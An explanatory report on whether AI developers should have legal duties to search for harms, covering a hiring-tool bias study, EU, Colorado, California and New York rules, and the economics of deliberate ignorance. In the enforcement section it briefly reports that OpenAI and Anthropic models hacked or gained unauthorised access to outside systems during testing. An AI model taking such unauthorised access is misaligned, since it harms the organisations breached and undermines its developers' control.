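# Should AI Developers Have to Look for Harms Before Anyone Complains?

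## What is a duty to search for harm?

A search duty is a legal obligation to look for harms or hazards without waiting for a complaint or an accident. Food plants, chemical works and many employers already have such duties, and legislators have begun to write them for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). The main alternative is complaint-driven enforcement, in which a regulator or court acts only when an affected person, or someone acting for them, reports a problem. The choice between the two depends a good deal on who can notice the harm. Harm from hiring software, for example, can be hard to notice.

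The company pymetrics sold large employers a screening tool built on short online games. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of people already in the job and returned "recommend" or "do not recommend". Recruiters were unlikely to look further at anyone the model did not recommend. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

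American regulators judge such tools by the four-fifths rule. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a statistically significant result below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. The tool passed when all applications were combined, recommending 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics's own researchers had earlier published a similar overall result. But people apply for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested each of the 1,746 positions separately, 10.62% violated the rule for Black applicants and 5.32% for Asian applicants. Roughly a quarter of all applications from Black applicants (39,986) went to positions that violated the rule for them. Averaging across jobs can hide even an extreme gap. For example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend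 both sexes equally often overall.

A ratio below 0.8 justifies a closer look, but these figures do not prove that anyone broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. According to a summary from Stanford (2026), they also do not yet know why the tool produced the gaps. They think their count is too low because most applicants had not stated their race.

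The applicants could hardly have found out whether the model disadvantaged a whole group, because each of them saw only one result, and a single rejection looks the same either way. An employer could have checked its own positions, but only if it had data on race, and each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect any. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission gathers yearly figures on the staff of larger companies, but these cover the people who work there, not the people a model turned away. Outsiders can run simulations. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) did this in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* and found significant discrimination in some résumé-screening systems, but a simulation cannot show what happened to real applicants. Only pymetrics held the whole record. The researchers who studied pymetrics saw that record because the company agreed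 to share it, on terms that gave it no veto, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

### From answering complaints to searching before release

At a minimum, the law can require a company to answer complaints. Under section 11 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, for example, an employer does not have to act on unequal pay until someone complains. The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *About pay equity* explains that the onus is on the individual who files a complaint.

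A duty to report what is known requires a little more. California requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report critical safety incidents, and penalises those that fail to. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the state created no new liability for the harms themselves. A reporting duty also covers only what the company has already noticed, so a vendor that never calculates its ratios for each position would have no bad ones to report.

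A duty to investigate after a warning sign is even more demanding. American meat plants must monitor the steps at which they can control contamination. They have to investigate only when a reading passes its limit, and they must then find the cause, remove it and keep the affected product off the market.

A search duty in the strict sense requires a company to look for harm even when nobody knows of any. Such a duty can run on a schedule. Canada added a scheduled duty to its complaint system for pay in 2021, when the Pay Equity Act came into force for federally regulated workplaces with ten or more employees. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Overview of the Pay Equity Act*, employers must sort jobs into classes, identify the mostly female and mostly male ones, estimate the value of the work and compare the pay. They have three years to produce a plan, must raise pay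 where they find a gap, and must update the plan every five years. The harm resembles the one in the hiring case, because an account technician who earns less than a truck mechanic whose work is worth the same to the company can hardly discover that from her own payslip.

The strictest duty is to search before release, which keeps a product off the market, or out of use, until someone has looked for harms. Medicines are the familiar example. New York City similarly bars employers from using a hiring tool without a recent bias audit. An early search doesn't remove the need for later ones. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before employers used it, but gaps still appeared once real applicants arrived.

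Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a moral argument that developers of AI assistants have a duty to search for harm. Users come to rely on an assistant over weeks or months, but the developer controls how it behaves, and users cannot inspect the training data or the monitoring. Lange compares the developer to a fiduciary, a person such as a trustee who must use discretion in someone else's interest, and argues that a fiduciary's duty of care obliges the developer to monitor for harm across users as a whole. The developer can breach that obligation even if no user comes to harm. The argument is weaker for hiring software, because an applicant who spends an afternoon on a vendor's games has built up no such relationship. The case for a search there has to rest mainly on the fact that nobody but the vendor can see a pattern of harm across applicants.

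### Rules about plans, methods and results

Most search duties in other industries are a form of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from two better-known types of rule by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. A technology standard governs the firm's operations by prescribing equipment or a method. A performance standard governs the output, for example by setting a maximum contamination rate, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage. It requires the firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to reduce them, but lets the firm choose the measures.

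For a hiring tool, a technology standard might prescribe a particular statistical method for removing bias. A performance standard might require a ratio of at least 0.8 for every position. A management-based rule would require the vendor to work out where its models could disadvantage a group, decide what to monitor and how often, and write down what it will do if a figure is unacceptable.

Food safety is the standard example. For most of the twentieth century, federal inspectors in American meat plants looked at carcasses and smelled them, a routine called "poke and sniff". Bacteria are hard to detect that way, so in 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant draws a flow chart of its process, lists what could go wrong at each stage and identifies the critical control points, the steps at which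 it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Regulators publish guides, but the plant itself sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, plans corrections in advance and keeps records.

Coglianese and Lazer find this approach attractive because a firm usually understands its own process better than an official does, and managers may find rules they wrote themselves more reasonable. Without a requirement, a firm may still not search because it expects the search to cost more than it gains, even where the search would have turned up something profitable. They recommend the approach chiefly for industries in which firms differ from one another and results are hard to measure. Their main reservation is that a firm with no commitment to the public goal can write a plan and gain little from it.

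A management-based rule nearly always includes a duty to search for harm, because a company has to identify hazards before it can plan for them. The other types of rule don't have to include one. A factory that installs the required filter, or stays under the emission limit, has complied even if it never looked for other dangers.

A duty to look for harm does not always include a duty to act on what is found. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through their plants and plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out. Canada's pay law does require employers to close any pay gap they find.

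### Patrols and alarms

An overseer also needs a way to find out whether the firm has done its duty. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the United States Congress can oversee the agencies to which it delegates work, which they called "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (Magazinnik, *Introduction to the American Political Process*). In fire alarm oversight, the overseer gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch on its behalf, such as access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and responds when they raise a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people bear the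 burden of watching, and members of Congress can spend their time on matters their voters already care about.

The same reasoning, with the same weaknesses, applies to a regulator and the firms it supervises. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) compare an overseer's possible sources of information. Direct monitoring takes time and effort. The supervised body knows most about its own conduct but may be reluctant to reveal it. Relying on third parties takes little effort, but they have their own interests and may mislead. Because informants always have the opportunity to lie, Lupia and McCubbins focus on whether they have a motive. In the hiring case, the problem arises earlier, because an alarm depends on an informed person to pull it, and a rejected applicant, however honest, does not know what the model did to everyone else.

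Whether a firm must search for harm is a separate question from how the regulator learns that it did not search. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people use "proactive" for both a firm that audits itself and an inspector who arrives uninvited. The answers combine in four ways. Where the firm has no duty to search, the regulator has to discover the harm rather than a failure to search.

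| | Officials go and look | Officials wait for a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Firm must search | US chemical plants must analyse their accident hazards, and inspectors may arrive unannounced | New York City employers must have hiring tools audited for bias, and the city has relied mainly on complaints to learn who did not |
| Firm need not search | Before 1996, inspectors examined carcasses in US meat plants that had no duty to analyse hazards | Under section 11 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, a worker who suspects unequal pay must file a complaint |

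People tend to overlook the top right-hand cell. A legislature can impose a demanding search duty and then leave its enforcement to complaints, but a missed search is hard to complain about because it causes no injury of its own. The complainant has to know that no analysis exists, or that the existing one is worthless. Publication helps because people can at least see when a public report is missing. Massachusetts treats its toxics plans as proprietary, so a factory's neighbours cannot read them or object to them.

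*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) advises legislators to turn agencies' duties into rights where the harm warrants it, so that an affected person can enforce them through a complaint or a civil action. The European Union's AI Act does not itself give citizens a right to sue over a breach, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that enforcement falls almost entirely on the EU's AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities. A right to sue would give people another way to bring harms to light, but it would help a job applicant only if the law also gave that applicant access to information that could reveal the harm.

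### How to tell whether a rule works

Evidence on whether search duties reduce harm comes mostly from industries older than AI, where researchers compare firms covered by a rule with similar firms that are not. Suppose that injuries at plants under a new rule fall from 10 per 100 workers to 7. The rule may have caused the drop, or machines may have become safer everywhere. If injuries at the comparison firms fell from 10 to 8 over the same years, the estimated effect of the rule is (7 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −1, or one fewer injury per 100 workers instead of three. The estimate holds only if injuries in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. State laws are useful for these comparisons because a plant in a state with a planning law often has a close counterpart in a state without one.

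Results from voluntary programmes can mislead because firms choose whether to join. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched with the metal-finishing industry in 1998. About 300 firms joined and could show that they had cut their environmental impact since 1992, but many of those improvements came before the programme began. Managers who care about pollution are more likely both to join and to cut pollution without the programme, so simply comparing members with non-members credits the programme with cuts those managers would have made anyway. The hiring study has a similar limitation because Pymetrics opened its records willingly, and vendors that keep theirs closed may have better or worse figures.

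## What does the law now require AI developers to look for?

As of December 2026, the strongest duties to search for harm in AI law apply to the companies that train the most capable models. The EU's AI Act will require vendors of hiring software, such as pymetrics, to look for risks to job applicants, but only from December 2027. Colorado passed a comparable requirement in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. California's and New York's laws for frontier developers cover catastrophes but not discrimination.

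Many of the rules in these laws are disclosure duties, which require a company to publish or pass on what it already knows. They are easy to mistake for a duty to find out more.

### The most capable models in the EU

The AI Act calls developers "providers". Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, as the European Commission explains, but none of these duties requires the provider to look for harm.

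Article 55 adds a duty to look for harms from models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) also lists adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Providers must start looking before release, because the duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

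Article 55 leaves open how to find a systemic risk, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure. The provider first lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on research, past incidents and what it knows about its own and similar models. It then works out where each risk would come from and how far the harm could spread, and keeps the risks that count as systemic. Four risks stay on the list whatever the provider concludes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each remaining risk, including these four, the provider writes scenarios of how the model could lead to the harm.

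Next the provider tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market, and keeps monitoring after that. This process is much like a meat plant's HACCP plan, in which the company also sets its own limits. The open-ended list at the start makes the process a real search, since a provider with only four named dangers to check could ignore a fifth. The list is also the hardest part for an outsider to check, because a short one may mean either that the model is safe or that the provider didn't look hard.

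Signatories to the Code must also assign people inside the company to oversee, own, monitor and check risks, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and must show the AI Office another way of doing so.

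### What the AI Office can do about a missing search

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or recall the model.

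Two of the new powers help the AI Office find out whether a provider has looked for harms. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information, and a provider that fails to respond or misleads it risks a fine. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can do this when the documents are insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. The provider must then give the Office access to the model, sometimes including its source code.

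According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues are not enough.

The Commission still used its formal powers within weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. More than 30 companies, which the Commission did not name, received requests. Mätzler notes that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the safety questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission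 asked how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, what they did about those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The question about recommendations is a good way to expose compliance that exists only on paper, because a company can commission an evaluation and then ignore it.

These requests appear to have been prompted by earlier incidents. In July, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models hacked a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic had reported that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) links the requests to these incidents. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高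 (2026) in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But the requests also went to many companies not involved in the incidents, and so far they are only a preliminary step before a possible investigation. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels for outside reports. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report a breach by the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. People who work with a provider can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for revealing that a provider failed to look for harms,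 because an employee may know that nobody ran the tests.

The AI Office is small for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, wants the staff to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident.

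### Hiring tools and other high-risk systems

The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must test the system before selling it and repeat the risk analysis throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use.

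Pymetrics tried to remove bias in advance, which is the kind of work Article 9 requires, but only monitoring of the kind Article 72 requires could have caught the gaps among real applicants. Even that monitoring might have missed them, because Article 72 does not specify a measure, and a vendor could have averaged its results across all jobs. For most stand-alone uses, including hiring, the provider also certifies its own compliance before sale, so an official may never review the choice of measure.

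None of this applies yet. The EU had planned to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amending law's recitals (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Those authorities will handle most enforcement for high-risk systems, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of their single point of contact.

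The same amendment makes searching for bias easier. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, and European privacy law tightly restricts the use of that data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. Until December 2027, the AI Act allows a hiring vendor to look for ethnic bias but does not require it to.

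### Colorado gives up its search duty

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered discrimination by AI systems that helped decide who got jobs, loans, housing and other important things. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked for amendments because he thought it too complex. On 14 May 2026 he signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the Act from 1 January 2027. The comparison below draws on the two statutes and on summaries by two law firms, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

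| Duty | 2024 Act | Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Developers and deployers take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination | No explicit duty |
| Developer's documents | Intended uses, foreseeable risks, and how the developer tested for discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, and risks the developer knows of |
| Risk programme | Deployer runs one | None |
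| Impact assessment | Deployer carries one out every year and after a major change | None |
| Notice to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice to the person | Before the decision, with reasons if it goes against them | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days if it goes against them |
| Correction and review | Person can correct wrong data and appeal | Person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, where commercially reasonable |

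The new law keeps or adjusts companies' duties to respond to individuals but drops their duties to look for patterns. Under the 2024 Act, a developer had to consider risks that it could reasonably have foreseen. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, it has to tell deployers only about "known risks", whether or not it has tested for discrimination. It must also give deployers instructions for monitoring the system, but the law does not explicitly require them to monitor it.

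So the person who was turned down now has to notice the harm first. If a Colorado employer rejects an applicant after a game-based test like the one pymetrics sold, it must describe the part the software played within 30 days and explain how to request further details, such as the product's name, its version and the sources of the personal data. The applicant can have wrong facts corrected, but not scores or predictions. The employer does not have to tell the applicant the selection rates of different groups. This procedure could catch a mix-up of two people's records, but it would probably miss the kind of gap that Bommasani and colleagues found.

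Goodwin expects companies to go on testing anyway, and notes that other laws, including Colorado's privacy act, may still require a risk assessment. The state's anti-discrimination law also still applies, and the new Act tells courts to divide the blame between developer and deployer according to fault. The Act also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor that can no longer pass that cost to its customers has a reason to test, if only to show later that it took care. But this incentive depends on the threat of a claim, and few rejected applicants could support one.

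Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave that office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is enough to answer some complaints but hardly enough to inspect anyone. When the attorney general finds a violation that can be fixed, the office must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before enforcing the law. The 2024 Act gave companies more reason to search for violations themselves, because it offered a defence to those that found and fixed a violation through their own testing or review and also followed a recognised risk framework.

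The details could still change. The attorney general published draft rules in August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft defines when AI "materially influences" a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. These definitions would make the individual's rights more precise but would not bring back the impact assessment.

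Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over the 2024 Act, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and a federal court paused enforcement of both the Act and its replacement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the repeal, thinks the new law may have removed the basis for some or all of the claims.

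### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must look for catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Tens of thousands of unfair rejections by a hiring tool would not count, however large the total loss.

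Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and whether it uses outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. SB 53 is a fairly pure management-based rule because the state does not choose the tests, so a developer can limit how much it has to look for by writing a modest framework.

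Separately, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

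From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and receive their frameworks, whereas California has no specialist body to do this. The version of the act that passed the legislature in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban.

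Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws but have not yet changed what these two require. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, but it would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it goes further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block a model (Stan, *Senate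 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). As far as public reporting shows, Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

### The rules side by side

| Law | Who searches | For what | When | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including four that every Code signatory must assess | Before release and during use; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; recall of the model |
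| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Before sale and during use; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Nobody; developers disclose the risks they know of | No search required | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation in most cases, usually after 60 days to put it right |
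| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Before release and during internal use; since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Under the developer's published framework; from 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

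## Why might a developer choose not to look?

Under Colorado's new law, a developer must tell its customers about the risks it knows of, so a developer that runs no tests has less to tell them. This is an example of knowledge-based liability, legal responsibility that begins or grows once a firm knows of a harm. Such rules can make looking for harms expensive even when the tests are cheap, because finding a harm can add to the firm's liability.

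In the 1990s, during a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled in production was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the results, and the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), the department would never have known of the violations if Coors had not looked.

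### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of containing a hazard that would cause harm valued at 100. The firm pays for the harm in full if the hazard is discovered, but complaints expose it only 5% of the time. A firm that doesn't look for the hazard can expect to pay 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5.

A search costs 1, whether or not there is anything to find. If the firm finds the hazard, it spends 5 on a fix that removes 70% of the harm. The other 30% remains, and the firm now holds test results and emails about it, which a regulator or a claimant's lawyer can demand. These records raise the chance that the firm pays for the remaining harm to 0.8. Its expected cost is

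1 + (0.1 × 5) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 30) = 1 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 3.9.

If the firm doesn't look, society bears the full expected harm, 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it does, society's expected cost falls to 1 + 0.5 + (0.1 × 30) = 4.5. These totals exclude the firm's payments because they only move money from one party to another. Searching would cut society's cost by more than half, but the firm saves 3.4 by not looking.

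If complaints expose the hazard with probability q, not looking costs the firm 10q on average, compared with 3.9 for looking. So the firm would search unprompted only if complaints exposed the hazard more than 39% of the time. These figures are invented, but complaints seem very unlikely to expose a hazard that often in a hiring tool, because each rejected applicant sees only one result.

Larger penalties do not give the firm a reason to search here. If it had to pay ten times the harm, not looking would cost 5 but searching would cost 25.5.

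### How liability can discourage a search

Early work was more optimistic. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) found that firms search as much as society would want under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. The example gives the same result if every hazard comes to light and the firm always pays, because the firm's costs are then the same as society's: 10 without a search and 4.5 with one. But Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a search in Shavell's model does not make a lawsuit or a fine any more likely.

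In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) examined how liability can discourage companies from looking for wrongdoing. American companies are liable for many crimes that their employees commit at work, even against orders. A company that monitors its staff deters some crimes, but it also uncovers others, and prosecutors can use what it finds. If the second effect is larger, monitoring raises the company's expected penalties, and a harsher penalty can lead to less monitoring.

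Pfaff and Sanchirico also find that the firm undervalues the repairs a search would make possible. In the example, fixing the hazard prevents 70 in harm to the public. But a firm that never looks expects to pay only 5 for the hazard if it exists (0.05 × 100), so it has little to gain from finding something to fix.

Insurance can further discourage a developer from looking. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, show that a firm may prefer not to know its risk even if finding out is free. An ignorant firm can buy cover at a price based on the average risk, whereas one that investigates may learn that its product is dangerous and face higher costs. Liability policies usually renew every year, though, so an insurer can restore some of the incentive to investigate by raising the premium of a firm with a bad record.

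### Compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

A duty to publish test results can discourage firms from testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm has to publish bad results too, so a test is worth less to it.

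For example, suppose a vendor earns 12 if a test shows its tool is fair and 2 if the test shows it is biased, and the two results are equally likely. Under compulsory disclosure, buyers take silence to mean that the vendor has not tested, and a silent vendor earns 6. A vendor that tests earns 7 on average, a gain of 1. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers know that a silent vendor may be hiding a bad result, so a silent vendor earns only 5. But a vendor that tests can publish a good result and earn 12, or hide a bad one and earn 5, which averages 8.5, a gain of 3.5. If the test costs 2, the vendor will run it only under voluntary disclosure.

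Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything a firm knows, but firms learn more when they may keep quiet. This conflict would disappear if the government could fully control how much firms test. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that officials know enough to do that, and the existing rules they cite are narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Colorado's new AI law requires no tests at all.

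### Negligence, reputation and voluntary searches

Ignorance is often no defence in a negligence case. A court can ask what a reasonable company would have known, so a firm that never looked may still have to pay. If the court treats searching and fixing as reasonable care, and excuses a firm that did both from paying for the remaining 30% of the harm, searching costs the firm 1.5 instead of 3.9. Not looking still costs only 0.5, because a court cannot consider what the firm should have known until someone brings a case. Searching would be cheaper only if complaints exposed the hazard more than 15% of the time, which is much lower than the earlier threshold of 39% but still three times the rate in the example.

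A firm's incentive to search also depends on the details of the negligence rule. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary, Shavell compared rules that consider only how carefully a firm acted with rules that also consider whether it informed itself, and found that only some of them lead to the right amount of searching. A claimant may also have to prove what a search would have found, which is difficult when nobody has done one.

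Reputation gives a firm another reason to search only if customers treat a firm that found and fixed a problem better than one that ignored it. A scandal drives away customers, on top of any damages the firm pays, but customers may punish bad news of any kind. If exposure cost the firm an extra 100 in lost sales whether or not it had searched, not searching would cost 1 and searching would cost 11.9. In hiring, the customers are employers, so the applicants who are harmed can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

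AI developers do search for harms voluntarily. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models and later let outside researchers examine its records. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their own models broke into other organisations' systems. In the economic models, firms care only about money, but people who work at these companies may well care about other things too. Developers also have commercial reasons to test, since a test can reveal a fault that customers would dislike, and a good result helps sell the product.

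The theory therefore suggests that developers will look least for harms that are expensive to fix and that outsiders are unlikely to notice, not that they will never look. A break-in at another company may well become known anyway, so a developer reveals less by reporting it. Pymetrics fits the theory less well, because hardly anyone outside the company could have found the gaps in its recommendations.

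### What happened to companies that knew

Accounting offers some of the clearest evidence that candour can hurt a company. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to assess their internal controls, the systems meant to keep their accounts accurate, and to report each year whether these work. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) studied 659 companies that had to restate, or correct, their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported serious weaknesses in their controls beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 admitted when they restated that the weaknesses had existed.

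The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, they were about 6% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, 5 to 10% more likely to face class-action lawsuits, and 15 to 26% more likely to have changes in top management. These comparisons allow for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. The researchers argue that this is because a manager who has reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later not to have known about it.

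This does not prove that candour harms companies overall, because the study covered only companies that had published wrong accounts. It leaves out those that reported a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate. Companies that gave a warning may also have had worse problems that the researchers could not measure. But the researchers also found no evidence that companies were penalised more for failing to report. An earlier paper, *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012), found that only a minority of restating companies with weak controls had acknowledged them in time, and that this share had fallen over the years. Section 404 already requires companies to look for weaknesses, so a legal duty to look may not achieve much if nobody penalises a company for looking badly.

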